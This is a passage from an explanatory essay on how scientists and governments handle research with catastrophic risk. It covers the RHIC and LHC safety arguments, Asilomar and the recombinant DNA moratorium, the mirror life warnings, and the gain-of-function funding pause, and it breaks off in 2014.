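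With 6 billion people alive, a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing everyone means 600,000 expected deaths. Kent thought no sane person would offer that as reassurance, and years later he guessed at how the mistake had happened. If a catastrophe at RHIC were almost certain, cosmic rays should already have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon. The Moon's chance of surviving them all would be e<sup>-10,000</sup>, effectively zero, so its survival rules out a near-certain catastrophe. But if the chance at RHIC were 1 in 10,000, only one dangerous strangelet would be expected on the Moon, and the Moon would have had a 37 percent chance (e<sup>-1</sup>) of surviving, so its survival is hardly evidence against a risk of that size.

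After Kent objected, the panel recalculated its bounds and removed both descriptions. Leaving aside the case where the Moon provides no bound, the most cautious bound in the new version is 1 in 100,000. That still allows up to 60,000 expected deaths, compared with 120 under Dar and colleagues' bound. The panel now said the theoretical arguments were enough on their own.

Kent accepted that this position might be defensible, but the public had heard a different argument. As he understood it, the US government had authorized the experiments partly because of the first version of the report, and widely reported reassurances had also relied on it. In April 2003 Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the unrevised report. Physicists often revise their papers, but officials who have acted on the first version have no reason to look for a later one. Kent thought the laboratory should have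 sought authorization again and told the press that its case had changed.

### Fixing the acceptable risk beforehand

To find out what risk might be acceptable, Kent looked at how regulators treat a more ordinary danger. Britain's National Radiological Protection Board required operators of nuclear waste sites to keep working until the annual risk of serious harm to the most exposed people was below one in a million. An accident of the kind the rule covers would typically kill fewer than ten people, so Kent took five as a representative number. The world's population was about a billion times larger. If killing a billion times as many people is at least a billion times as bad, the equivalent limit is

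10<sup>-6</sup> ÷ 10<sup>9</sup> = 10<sup>-15</sup> per year.

The exploding-star bound works out at 2 × 10<sup>-9</sup> a year, about two million times higher. Counting future generations lowers the limit to 10<sup>-22</sup>.

Regulators use different rules, and another rule would have produced a different limit. Kent granted that the benefits of research might justify a looser limit and did not expect everyone to agree on a number. But he wanted people to debate the limit before anyone had a particular machine to defend. Otherwise, the scientists the laboratory chooses to consult set the standard, and outsiders may reasonably suspect that the review exists to support a decision already made. Research into whether the limit could be met should also start early. He thought that in Brookhaven's case, more theoretical work and a cautious first round of experiments could have substantially lowered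 the bounds on the risk.

People at CERN and Brookhaven had discussed a comparison with asteroids, but it did not persuade Kent. He wrote that an industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year would get little sympathy for pointing out that far more people die of natural causes.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Kent took the published bounds at face value. Ord and colleagues asked what happens if the argument behind a number has a flaw. They used two symbols: X means that the catastrophe occurs, and A means that the safety argument is sound. Since the argument is either sound or unsound, the catastrophe can come about in two ways, and the total probability is the sum of the two:

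P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|¬A) P(¬A)

- P(X|A) is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. This is the figure in the safety report.
- P(A) is the probability that the argument is sound.
- P(X|¬A) is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is unsound.
- P(¬A) is the probability that the argument is unsound, or 1 − P(A).

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. A reader finds the argument very solid and gives it only a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed. Even if it is flawed, the reader thinks a catastrophe unlikely, and puts that at 1 in 1,000 too. Then

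P(X) = (10<sup>-9</sup> × 0.999) + (10<sup>-3</sup> × 10<sup>-3</sup>) ≈ 10<sup>-6</sup>.

Allowing for a possible mistake in the report raises the risk from one in a billion to about one in a million, and nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility of a mistake. If the report had said 10 percent, the same allowance would barely have changed the estimate.

Ord and colleagues took the 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw from a study of biomedical journals, which estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They acknowledged that the rate of flaws may be lower in physics. However, many flawed papers are never retracted.

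### Errors of theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues divided the errors in an argument into errors of theory, model and calculation. The theory is the general science, such as Newton's laws. The model is the theory applied to a particular case, which involves choices such as which planets to include when predicting an asteroid's path. The calculation works out the answer. An argument is sound only if all three are good enough for the purpose.

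Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age is an example of an error of theory. He calculated how long the planet would have taken to cool and got 20 to 40 million years. This was more than a hundred times too low because physicists did not yet know that radioactive decay produces heat.

The Castle Bravo test of March 1954 was a case of an error in the model. American weapons designers expected this hydrogen bomb to release the energy of 4 to 8 megatons of TNT, but it released 15. They understood the nuclear physics, but their model left out a reaction in one form of lithium that supplied much of the energy. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. The designers worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that had calculated that a bomb would not ignite the air.

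Calculation errors are the most mundane reason a risk estimate can be wrong. Hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1 or 2 percent of the time, even though they know a mistake could kill a patient. Programmers used a standard search routine in Java for nine years before somebody found that it failed on very long lists. Ord and colleagues assumed that risk analysts are more careful than hospital staff, but still thought 1 in 1,000 was a reasonable estimate of the chance of error in a simple calculation.

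Small chances of error add up in a long argument. Dar and colleagues needed about 30 steps to get from cosmic rays to their bound on the danger from strangelets. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.9999<sup>30</sup> ≈ 0.3 percent.

That is about 150,000 times the bound of 2 in 100 million. An error in one step would leave the bound unsupported, but it would not mean that the collider was dangerous.

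### What survivors can observe

One flaw in the collider arguments remained uncorrected for years after RHIC started up. The Earth's survival is weak evidence that natural disasters of the feared kind are rare, because nobody would be here to notice if one had happened. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) tried to find evidence without this bias.

Tegmark and Bostrom supposed that disasters strike at random, once every τ years on average, so that a place has a chance of e<sup>-t/τ</sup> of escaping for t years. If τ were short, most surviving observers should live on planets that formed early in the history of the universe, but the Earth formed rather late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. From this they concluded with 99.9 percent confidence that τ is more than 1.1 billion years. They took the Brookhaven report to show that nature would set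 off such disasters at least 1,000 times as often as colliders would, and so put the annual risk from colliders below 10<sup>-12</sup>.

Kent, in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, found what he called a fundamental error in the repair. If disasters strike existing planets at a constant rate, a planet that formed late is just as likely to survive its first few billion years as one that formed early, so the Earth's formation date is no evidence about the rate. The argument works only for disasters that could ruin a region of space before any planet had formed there, such as a change in the vacuum, and not for asteroids or strangelets. He also objected that the factor of 1,000 shrinks to 10 under the Brookhaven panel's most cautious assumptions. He disputed that a risk of 10<sup>-12</sup> a year was "reassuringly small", since it is a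 thousand times higher than his limit based on radiation rules.

In their extended version, dated December 2005, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent and others for spotting loopholes in their earlier correction. They use the Earth's late formation mainly to put an upper limit on the risk of vacuum decay. For black holes and strangelets, they point to other planets and very old stars, which could have been destroyed without killing everyone on Earth. Ord and colleagues cite the episode as a demonstrated flaw in a safety case on which RHIC had been running for five years.

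### Objections to the formula

One objection is that the formula would forbid everything, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that nobody can describe how a pencil would do it, so holding it is as likely to cause disaster as dropping it, and the two risks cancel. With the colliders, physicists had written out the steps by which a disaster might happen, and switching the machine off would have prevented it.

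Mistakes can also make a report too pessimistic, but when the reported figure is one in a billion, doubt about the argument nearly always raises the total, because almost any reasonable value for P(X|¬A) is higher. Ord and colleagues also applied the formula to their own paper. Even if there is a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and that one in a billion should stand, the 10 percent chance that they are right raises the estimate to about one in 10 million.

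The objection that nobody knows P(X|¬A), the probability of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed, is much harder to answer. In the table, the reported risk is fixed at one in a billion, the chance of a flaw at one in a thousand, and the population at 8 billion.

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Total probability | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion | 16 |
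| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 8,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 |

The answer depends almost entirely on P(X|¬A), the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed, and Ord and colleagues concede that we have very little idea how to choose that number. They therefore used the formula in reverse, asking what someone would have to believe to approve the Large Hadron Collider. If the limit were 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, P(X|¬A) would have to be below 0.15 percent. They thought nobody should assume a value that low without giving reasons.

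Physicists would say they had given reasons. Jaffe and colleagues considered it reasonable to assume that the laws of physics do not suddenly break down when conditions change only slightly. A flaw in a bound also does not make the disaster itself more likely, so P(X|¬A), the probability of disaster if the argument is flawed, may be tiny. When Kent asked about the wartime calculation of whether the air could ignite, Hans Bethe replied through a colleague that it allowed no meaningful statement about probability, because the conditions needed for ignition could not arise.

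This answer is good where the physics is well tested and the margin is enormous, but weaker where the conclusion depends on a judgment, such as the Brookhaven panel's guess about how fast strangelets would move. A report that calls a disaster impossible only sets P(X|A) to zero. It does not change the other half of the formula, which covers the chance of disaster if the argument is wrong.

### Adding independent arguments

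The best remedy is a second argument that does not depend on the first. If each argument has a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail is one in a million. Ord and colleagues praised the layered arguments in Giddings and Mangano's black-hole paper for this reason.

But independence is easy to overstate. Suppose one in ten of the possible flaws lies in an assumption both arguments share. The chance that both fail is then about 1 in 10,000, so the second argument has reduced the danger by a factor of ten instead of a thousand. Kent made this point about RHIC, where the limits from astronomy relied on some of the same theory as the argument they were meant to support. Ord and colleagues thought the safety report on the Large Hadron Collider should not settle the question, despite its layers of argument, and wanted people from outside physics to help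 with the next one.

The two criticisms are also hard to satisfy together. If an argument has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, it can meet Kent's limit of 10<sup>-15</sup> a year only if the annual chance of catastrophe given a flaw is below 10<sup>-12</sup>. It is hard to imagine how anyone could show that. An organization that adopts such a limit is in practice deciding which dangers it considers physically possible, and should say so.

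### Posner's board

The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner thought that scientists should not make these decisions alone. In his 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* he proposed a federal board to review research projects in certain fields, with the power to forbid any that posed an undue risk to human survival. Cost-benefit analysis was to guide such decisions, and he tried it on RHIC. *The Black Hole Case* sets out his figures. He valued a life at $50,000, multiplied by 6 billion people and doubled the result to allow for future generations, which made extinction a loss of $600 trillion, or about $500 trillion after discounting. He put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10 million a year. Over ten years the sum was

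$2.1 billion in benefits − $1.7 billion in costs − $0.5 billion in expected loss = −$0.1 billion.

On these figures RHIC was not worth running. But Posner said he had plucked the benefits "out of the air", and he valued a life at about $50,000, while economists infer roughly $5 million from the extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs. He defended the lower value by arguing that people ask for disproportionately little to accept very small risks. Johnson replied that an improbable death is just as bad as any other. At $5 million per life, and ignoring future generations, the expected loss is $30 billion and the project looks terrible. With slightly higher benefits and $35,000 per life, Johnson got a gain of $1.1 billion.

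The probability was just as uncertain. In *The End of the World As We Know It?*, a review of the book for Harvard's student newspaper, Hemel reports that Posner picked a point between published figures of 1 in 500,000 and 1 in 500 million. The physicists had offered their figures as bounds, but Posner treated the point he picked as an estimate. Hemel also gives Posner's 1 in 10 million as the chance over the whole decade, while Johnson gives it as the chance per year. That difference alone would turn the loss into a gain of $350 million.

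Harvard physicists told Hemel that weighing the collider's risks against its benefits was pointless. One put the risk at "for all intents and purposes, zero", and another said that such weighing helps only when the risk is not zero. A board would therefore have had to decide whether there was any risk before it could compare risks with benefits. It might still have been useful, because its members would not have been waiting to use the collider and could have announced a standard before anyone applied.

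### Red and blue teams

The physicist Francesco Calogero, a former head of the Pugwash disarmament conferences, wrote in 2000 that many colleagues who discussed RHIC with him, including friends, seemed more concerned with public relations than with complete objectivity. Ord and colleagues credit him with the idea of splitting a review between two teams to find flaws before a decision is made. A blue team tries to assess the risk objectively, while a red team tries to show that the danger is real. They criticize each other's work over several rounds, revising their models and estimates each time.

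The collider disputes had critics but no red team. Kent, Wagner and Plaga worked on their own initiative, and no laboratory had to answer them or wait for the exchange to finish. An appointed red team would have had time, access to the data and a right to a reply. It could also raise objections out of duty that its members did not believe, or share the blue team's blind spots because both came from the same small field. Ord and colleagues thought that such methods, together with independent repetition of the calculations, could often cut the chance of error by several orders of magnitude, but they did not test this.

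### The collider lawsuits

Several opponents of the Large Hadron Collider went to court. A Swiss court dismissed one case in 2008 because CERN has immunity under its treaty with Switzerland. A German plaintiff sued to make the German government use its CERN membership to stop the collider from running at full power. The plaintiff lost and appealed to the Federal Constitutional Court. The European Court of Human Rights sent a short email refusing a request for emergency measures, without giving reasons.

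Walter Wagner, whose letter had started the RHIC controversy, and Luis Sancho sued the US government in Hawaii. They argued that it owed the public an environmental impact statement because it had helped to pay for the collider. Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case because American involvement was too slight to give her jurisdiction. She suggested that the dispute belonged in politics, and wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists".

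None of these rulings addressed whether the collider was safe. Johnson argues that a court's usual methods would fail if it did reach that question. A judge might have to hear a request for an emergency halt within ten days, on physics that even other physicists find hard to follow. American courts screen scientific testimony partly by asking whether a theory can be tested, but the test here was the experiment the plaintiffs wanted to stop. Courts also ask whether other scientists accept the theory, but those scientists' judgment was what was in dispute. Johnson adds that nearly every expert witness would fear either for their career or for the planet.

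He does not think courts should therefore stay out. If they always refuse such cases, no one outside a field can review its members' shared view that their own work is safe. But if they halt whatever they can't understand, anyone with a frightening theory can stop any complicated project. Courts do sometimes act against dangers that may never happen. In a 1940s case, a Kentucky railroad sued to stop a coal company from removing the pillars that held up its mine, because the hillside might slide onto the tracks. The trial judge refused, partly because a deadly landslide would require an unlikely coincidence, but the appeals court reversed the decision.

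Johnson proposes that judges examine the people and organizations behind a safety claim, as they are trained to do, rather than the equations. They would look for signs that the theory might be defective, that the work might contain mistakes, that the organization was inclined to believe what suited it, and that money or career interests had influenced the assessors. His model is the inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, which blamed NASA's culture as much as the piece of foam that broke the heat shield.

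A judge would have found plenty to examine at CERN. In a 2008 talk at Oxford, Michelangelo Mangano, co-author of the main paper on black-hole safety, said that most of the laboratory's member governments were "desperately waiting for the right opportunity to shut down the place". Even an honest physicist who believes that has a strong reason to avoid giving those governments an opportunity.

Evidence of this kind can help a judge estimate how likely a safety argument is to be flawed, P(¬A) in the formula. It doesn't show what would happen if the argument were flawed, and an assessor with every reason to be biased may still have the physics right. Johnson's inquiry is therefore better for deciding whether a laboratory must get a new review from outsiders than for deciding whether its machine may run.

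## Stopping by agreement among scientists: recombinant DNA and mirror life

The collider laboratories kept preparing their machines while panels reviewed their safety. In 1974, molecular biologists instead stopped some of their own experiments before anyone knew how dangerous the work was. The moratorium was voluntary, and nobody had the power to punish a scientist who ignored it.

Such a pause begins when someone in the field raises an alarm. Respected colleagues then name the experiments they want everyone to postpone and say what should happen before work resumes. If others comply, scientists have time to assess the danger and agree on precautions. When the pause ends, rules usually replace it, and someone has to maintain them after the alarm has faded.

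### From one experiment to a public letter

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to combine bacterial genes with DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters. His student Janet Mertz wanted to see whether the virus's DNA would multiply inside *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. When Mertz described the plan at a summer course, one of the teachers, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. Berg consulted other colleagues and by the fall had postponed the step involving *E. coli*. Fredrickson, who directed the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) from 1975 to 1981, recounts these events in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991).

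At a meeting on tumor viruses in January 1973, scientists argued about how many deaths such research might justify. Francis Black of Yale said that the deaths of five or ten people might be a small loss compared with the lives that cancer research could save. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, replied that the people who died might have no connection with the experiments and would certainly get none of the fame.

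That June, at a conference in New Hampshire, Herbert Boyer described an enzyme that made it much easier to join DNA from different organisms. Two listeners asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to make time to discuss the hazards. On the last morning, the participants took about half an hour to decide to ask the National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee. They also voted, by a smaller majority, to publish their request.

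The Academy was slow to respond, the virologist David Baltimore (2022) recalled, and eventually asked Berg to take charge. In April 1974, Berg met six colleagues, including Baltimore and Watson. One of them, Norton Zinder, said that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do the experiments. Four more scientists signed the resulting letter, including Boyer's collaborator Stanley Cohen, who worked on plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another. Cohen had noticed that the group had no plasmid expert, feared that the group would restrict his field, and threatened to write his own letter.

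In the published letter, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to join them in deferring two types of experiment:

1. Making new plasmids that might give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that those strains lacked. This also covered new combinations of resistance to medically useful antibiotics, unless plasmids with the same combination already existed in nature.
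2. Linking DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other DNA that copies itself.

They asked colleagues to weigh carefully, but not to stop, a third type of experiment, which joined animal DNA to the DNA of plasmids or of viruses that infect bacteria. These experiments were risky because many animal cells contain sequences resembling those of tumor viruses. They also asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee and proposed an international meeting early the next year. The signers acknowledged that they were worried about a potential danger nobody had demonstrated, and that the pause might end some worthwhile research altogether.

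### Four days at Asilomar

The meeting took place in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference center on the California coast. About 150 people attended, some 60 of them from outside the United States, and Berg had the final say on who was invited. Sixteen journalists came on condition that they file no stories until it ended.

Nearly all the scientists at the conference were molecular biologists, and few had worked on epidemics. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had done such work, asked one panel's members to raise their hands if they had experience with organisms that cause epidemic disease. They admitted that they probably had too little. The French biologist Philippe Kourilsky regretted the absence of ecologists. A group called Science for the People sent an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate the work alone, and that the moratorium should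 continue until the public had a say. The conference never formally discussed the letter.

Watson now wanted to end the pause without detailed restrictions, and Singer asked him what had changed in six months. The British biologist Sydney Brenner had more success promoting biological containment, the use of bacteria and viruses so weakened that they could not survive outside a laboratory. If that worked, scientists could resume experiments they would otherwise have to defer or confine to a few expensive buildings. Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist, was the only member of the virus panel who refused to sign its first report. He wanted scientists to wait for safer vectors, the plasmids or viruses that carry DNA into a cell, before combining animal-virus DNA with other DNA. A day later the whole panel endorsed both biological containment and secure laboratories.

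On the last evening, the law professor Roger Dworkin explained how courts might hold scientists and their institutions liable for an accident. According to Fredrickson, the lawyers' warnings made the scientists more determined to show that they could finish what they had begun. The organizers stayed up writing a statement, which the participants first saw the next morning, with only a few hours of the meeting left.

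Berg had hoped to avoid formal votes, but Brenner proposed testing support for one sentence, "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over," and a large majority raised their hands. Berg later called for a vote on the whole provisional statement. Four or five people opposed it, including Watson, Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. Cohen protested that he could not support a statement without seeing its wording. Anderson voted in favor, and said 15 years later that he had not had time to consider all the issues and so could not be completely negative. The organizers edited the text further after the meeting. The vote is therefore good evidence that participants wanted to resume work under some kind of rules, but weaker evidence that they agreed on these particular ones.

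### Matching containment to risk

The final version of the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out the principle that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. It defined four levels of containment.

| Level | Typical experiments | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Lab coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection |
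| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes; most DNA from cold-blooded animals | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that makes a spray |
| Moderate | DNA from animal viruses, mammals or birds | Gloves, air pressure kept below that outside, hosts that multiply poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Work that could produce an organism able to cause severe disease or ecological damage | Air locks, showers, treated air and waste, rigorously tested weak hosts |

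Some experiments remained off limits because no existing laboratory or host seemed safe enough. These experiments involved DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, genes for toxins, or more than ten liters of a culture able to make harmful products.

Unlike the physicists at Brookhaven, the biologists gave no upper bound on the risk and never said what probability of an outbreak they would accept. They called their first estimates intuitive and the four categories interim. That left a lot to judgment, but new evidence could move an experiment up or down a category without anyone having to defend or abandon a number.

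The NIH's new advisory committee met the day after the conference and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. The NIH issued formal guidelines in 1976, which scientists had to follow to keep their NIH funding. Companies had no such obligation, but Baltimore later said that they all complied.

### How the rules loosened

At Asilomar, Anderson and a colleague presented evidence that *E. coli* K-12, the standard laboratory strain, was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria, but the discussion moved too fast for most people to absorb the evidence. Participants at a 1977 conference in Falmouth, Massachusetts, used similar reasoning to dismiss the fear that the strain might easily become a dangerous pathogen. The NIH did not substantially relax its guidelines until the end of 1978, but it eventually revised them nearly 30 times. By 1995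 most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated, and good high schools taught some of them.

Berg and Singer (1995) reported in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that scientists had done millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health. This record is stronger evidence of safety than it would be for a disaster that would kill everyone, because people would have survived most outbreaks and could have reported them. But it covers only the experiments that the rules allowed, and would miss any illness nobody traced to a laboratory. Researchers had also found that species exchange DNA in nature, which provided a second argument that the experiments were safe.

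The feared danger turned out not to exist, so the outcome doesn't show that the precautions would have worked against a real one. Grace (2015) examined this in *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study for an institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI. She imagined that organisms escape from laboratories once a month and that safety rules halve the rate. The rules would halve the harm from an organism that causes a brief stomach ache, but they would delay the harm from one that destroys civilization by only about a month. Grace also notes that the weakened *E. coli* strains turned out to be hardier than their designers had believed, so that part of the safety case was flawed.

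### Why the pause held

Berg and Singer wrote that scientists universally observed the moratorium, and the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* gives the same account. Nobody enforced the moratorium, so the claim seems to rest largely on the memories of people in the field, including Berg, who had led the call for it. A secret violation might have gone unnoticed, but the field was competitive and full of critics, so publishing a forbidden experiment would have attracted attention.

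Biologists did not always keep such promises. In the early 1970s the NIH shared certain viruses only with outside scientists who signed an agreement to take precautions, and Fredrickson reports that a number of them broke the agreement. Several features of the 1974 pause probably made scientists more likely to comply.

The field was small, and many of its leading figures had signed the letter. The signers could have done the experiments they were asking others to give up. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, sent out hundreds of copies of a 16-page memorandum pledging to stop the type 1 work he was already doing. The organizers had kept the list of experiments short, partly so that others would accept it, and most biologists still had plenty to do. The planned meeting also gave the pause a likely end. Someone who disagreed with the letter could wait seven months and argue the case in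 California, which was much easier than defying the leaders of the field.

Funding also mattered, because the NIH paid for most of the American research, although it did not enforce the pause. In France, a government research agency reviewing grants in the summer of 1974 imposed a similar halt, so compliance there was not purely voluntary. Scientists also feared that outsiders would regulate them if they did not regulate themselves. Few companies had a stake in the work yet. The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that a similar agreement would be harder to reach today, because fields are larger and commercial pressure and competition are stronger.

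One successful pause cannot show which of these conditions were necessary. The short list and the planned end are the easiest to copy, since the organizers of a future pause can choose them but not the size of their field or who funds it.

### A narrow agenda, and who set it

Baltimore opened the conference by excluding two subjects, biological weapons and the ethics of genetic engineering. The historian Sheldon Krimsky, whose criticisms Grace discusses, thought this reduced the meeting to assessing the experiments its participants wanted to do. Berg and Singer replied that there had been little time and that uses such as altering human genes were still too remote to discuss usefully. Baltimore and Berg believe the meeting succeeded because it kept to scientific questions. Grace cites a similar effort on stem cells that failed because the disagreement was about values.

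That is a fair defense of how the organizers used four days, but a weaker one of how people later treated Asilomar as a model for governing science in general, because it suggests that the method works only when participants already share most of their values. One of the conference's working groups had warned about military uses and recommended banning them by treaty, so at least some participants thought the subject was urgent.

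The conference also fails the test of independence. Berg, Watson and Singer noticed that scientists tended to consider their own experiments safe and other people's possibly dangerous. Pollack, who had raised the first alarm, admitted that he would probably have rationalized his concern away if it had threatened his own research. In Berg's defense, he seems to have chosen some participants because they were worried, and he credited the journalists with keeping the conference from looking like a secret meeting. Krimsky suggested asking health and environmental organizations to nominate participants, but conceded that the organizers might then have lost control of the issue.

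The scientists lost some control over the research anyway. Legislators drafted bills to govern it, and opponents asked courts to forbid it. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, imposed its own ban, then set up a review board made up mostly of nonscientists. No federal law passed, and Berg and Singer argue that openness earned scientists flexible rules instead of rigid ones. Yet in 1977 a television interviewer asked Berg whether he regretted speaking out. According to Distillations, he said, "In that time and place it was the right thing to do," but he did not know what he would answer if he had to do it over.

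People who had no part in the decision had good reason to object, since an escaped organism would have affected them too. Involving them earlier might have slowed the agreement, but the organizers faced years of public argument after they thought they had settled the matter.

Hurlbut (2025) wrote in *Taking responsibility* that Asilomar's main legacy was its approach to scientific self-regulation, more than any specific rule. A fiftieth-anniversary meeting at the same site in February 2025 had a broader agenda that included biological weapons, which Baltimore had ruled out as a topic in 1975, and synthetic cells, a category that would include mirror life.

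### The warning about mirror life

Many of life's molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, left-handed and right-handed, and living things mostly use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made one, but Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, estimates that scientists might be able to make one in 10 to 30 years.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) against trying to create such life. One of them, Katarzyna Adamala, had worked toward making a mirror cell. The group feared that mirror bacteria could evade much of the immunity that protects people, animals and plants, and that natural predators might not keep the bacteria in check. A technical report of about 300 pages accompanied the article. McCarty and Moorhouse, in *The Dangers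 of Mirrored Life*, summarize the report's claim that such organisms might spread across the world, kill people and drive vulnerable species to extinction. They add that the risks are uncertain but that it would be better not to find out.

Adamala and colleagues argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria, even with built-in containment, unless strong evidence emerged that they would be safe. This is stricter than Asilomar, where the use of weakened organisms allowed most of the work to resume. The group also had broader expertise than the 1975 meeting. Its members included immunologists, plant disease specialists, evolutionary biologists and biosecurity experts, as well as people who build synthetic cells.

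They presented the article as the start of a discussion. *Planetary Protection & Biosafety*, a summary of the technical report, mentions follow-up events at the University of Manchester and the National University of Singapore, where others could examine the findings and discuss how to prevent the risks. John Glass, a synthetic biologist and one of the 38, said in 2025 that pretty much everyone agreed creating mirror life was "a very, very bad idea". In 2026 a US policy on dangerous biological research named mirror organisms.

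### Where to draw the line

Scientists can agree not to build a mirror organism and still disagree about how much of the research leading up to it should stop. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, explains that mirror molecules could lead to more effective medicines and help scientists understand life at its most basic level. A mirror molecule can't reproduce, so it does not pose the same danger as a mirror cell. But some of the methods for making these molecules might also help someone build a mirror cell. Cara (2026), in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, reports that some scientists want to ban or at least heavily restrict the research.

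The best argument against a broad ban is that it would hold back medicines and basic research now, while the danger is decades away and depends on predictions about an organism nobody has seen. The argument for an early limit is that each step makes the next one easier, so if scientists stop only at the last step, they may leave it within reach of somebody less cautious. A limit set just before the creation of a living cell would protect nearly all useful research but give little warning. Restricting work on mirror molecules would give more warning, but it would also block much of that research.

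The 1974 letter named two types of experiment, but there appears to be no comparable agreed limit for mirror-life research. In July 2026 Ireland still described the limit as a question for scientists to work out, and in November Glickstein described the policy discussions as emerging.

The recombinant DNA pause offers less guidance on mirror life than its fame suggests. Baltimore told Grace that participants at Asilomar spent little time on dangers more than about five years away, because they had enough to do with experiments that were already possible. Scientists in 1974 gave up work they could have started that week, so their colleagues could soon see whether they meant it. Someone who promises not to make a mirror bacterium gives up almost nothing today, because nobody can make one yet. That makes the promise easier to obtain, but it won't be tested until the work is feasible and perhaps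 profitable.

Evidence about mirror life will also be harder to gather than evidence about recombinant DNA was. Biologists could test whether ordinary laboratory *E. coli* survived in the human gut without first making the hybrids they feared. Researchers can learn something about mirror life from how immune systems respond to mirror molecules, but the most direct test would require making the organism they are trying to avoid. A pause that ends only when someone demonstrates safety could therefore last indefinitely. Its supporters would have to persuade people who are still in school today and who will later work in countries and for funders that may have had no part in the original agreement.

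## Stopping by withholding funds: gain-of-function research from 2011 to 2017

Influenza researchers also agreed to a pause in 2012. It lasted a year and left the field as divided as before. In October 2014 the US government stopped some of their experiments by refusing to fund them.

A funding pause is easy to impose. It needs no new law, and the scientists don't have to agree to it. The funder only has to describe the work it will no longer support, write to the laboratories it thinks are doing that work, and say what has to happen before payments resume. But the pause binds only people who depend on that funder, and somebody has to use the time to find out how dangerous the work is. In this case, the government hired a consulting firm to assess the risks and benefits.

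### Two papers on bird flu

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, told a conference in Malta that he had made H5N1 bird flu contagious between ferrets. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* recounts that Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who has laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached the same general conclusion with a different experiment. People very rarely caught H5N1 from each other, but about 60 percent of those known to have caught it had died. The NIH had funded both projects.

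The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of experts that advises the US government, reviewed the papers before publication. In December 2011 the board recommended that journals print the conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. The following month Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other influenza researchers announced a 60-day halt to experiments of this kind. In March the board read revised versions and reversed its recommendation, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Journals published both within three months.

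The researchers extended their moratorium and ended it in January 2013. Most of the signers wanted to do the work, and they decided for themselves when to resume. Some governments used the year to write stricter containment rules, but nobody produced an estimate of the risk that both sides accepted. Later in 2013, 22 virologists announced their interest in similar experiments on another bird flu, H7N9. Klotz and Sylvester noted in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* (2014) that there were no international rules for deciding whether such projects should go ahead.

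In the summer of 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) disclosed several accidents in its laboratories. In one, staff had shipped a flu sample without knowing that it contained H5N1. On July 14 scientists calling themselves the Cambridge Working Group warned that accidents with newly created pandemic pathogens raised "grave new concerns" (quoted in ZNetwork's *An Accident Waiting to Happen*). They wanted experiments that create such pathogens curtailed until someone had assessed the risks. A rival group, Scientists for Science, replied within weeks that laboratories could do the work safely and that it was essential for understanding disease.

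### The October 2014 pause

On October 17, 2014, the White House halted new federal funding for research that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading between them through the air. SARS and MERS are severe lung diseases caused by coronaviruses. The government also asked researchers who already had money for such work, from any source, to stop voluntarily. Laboratories could still study natural viruses, and surveillance and vaccine programs continued.

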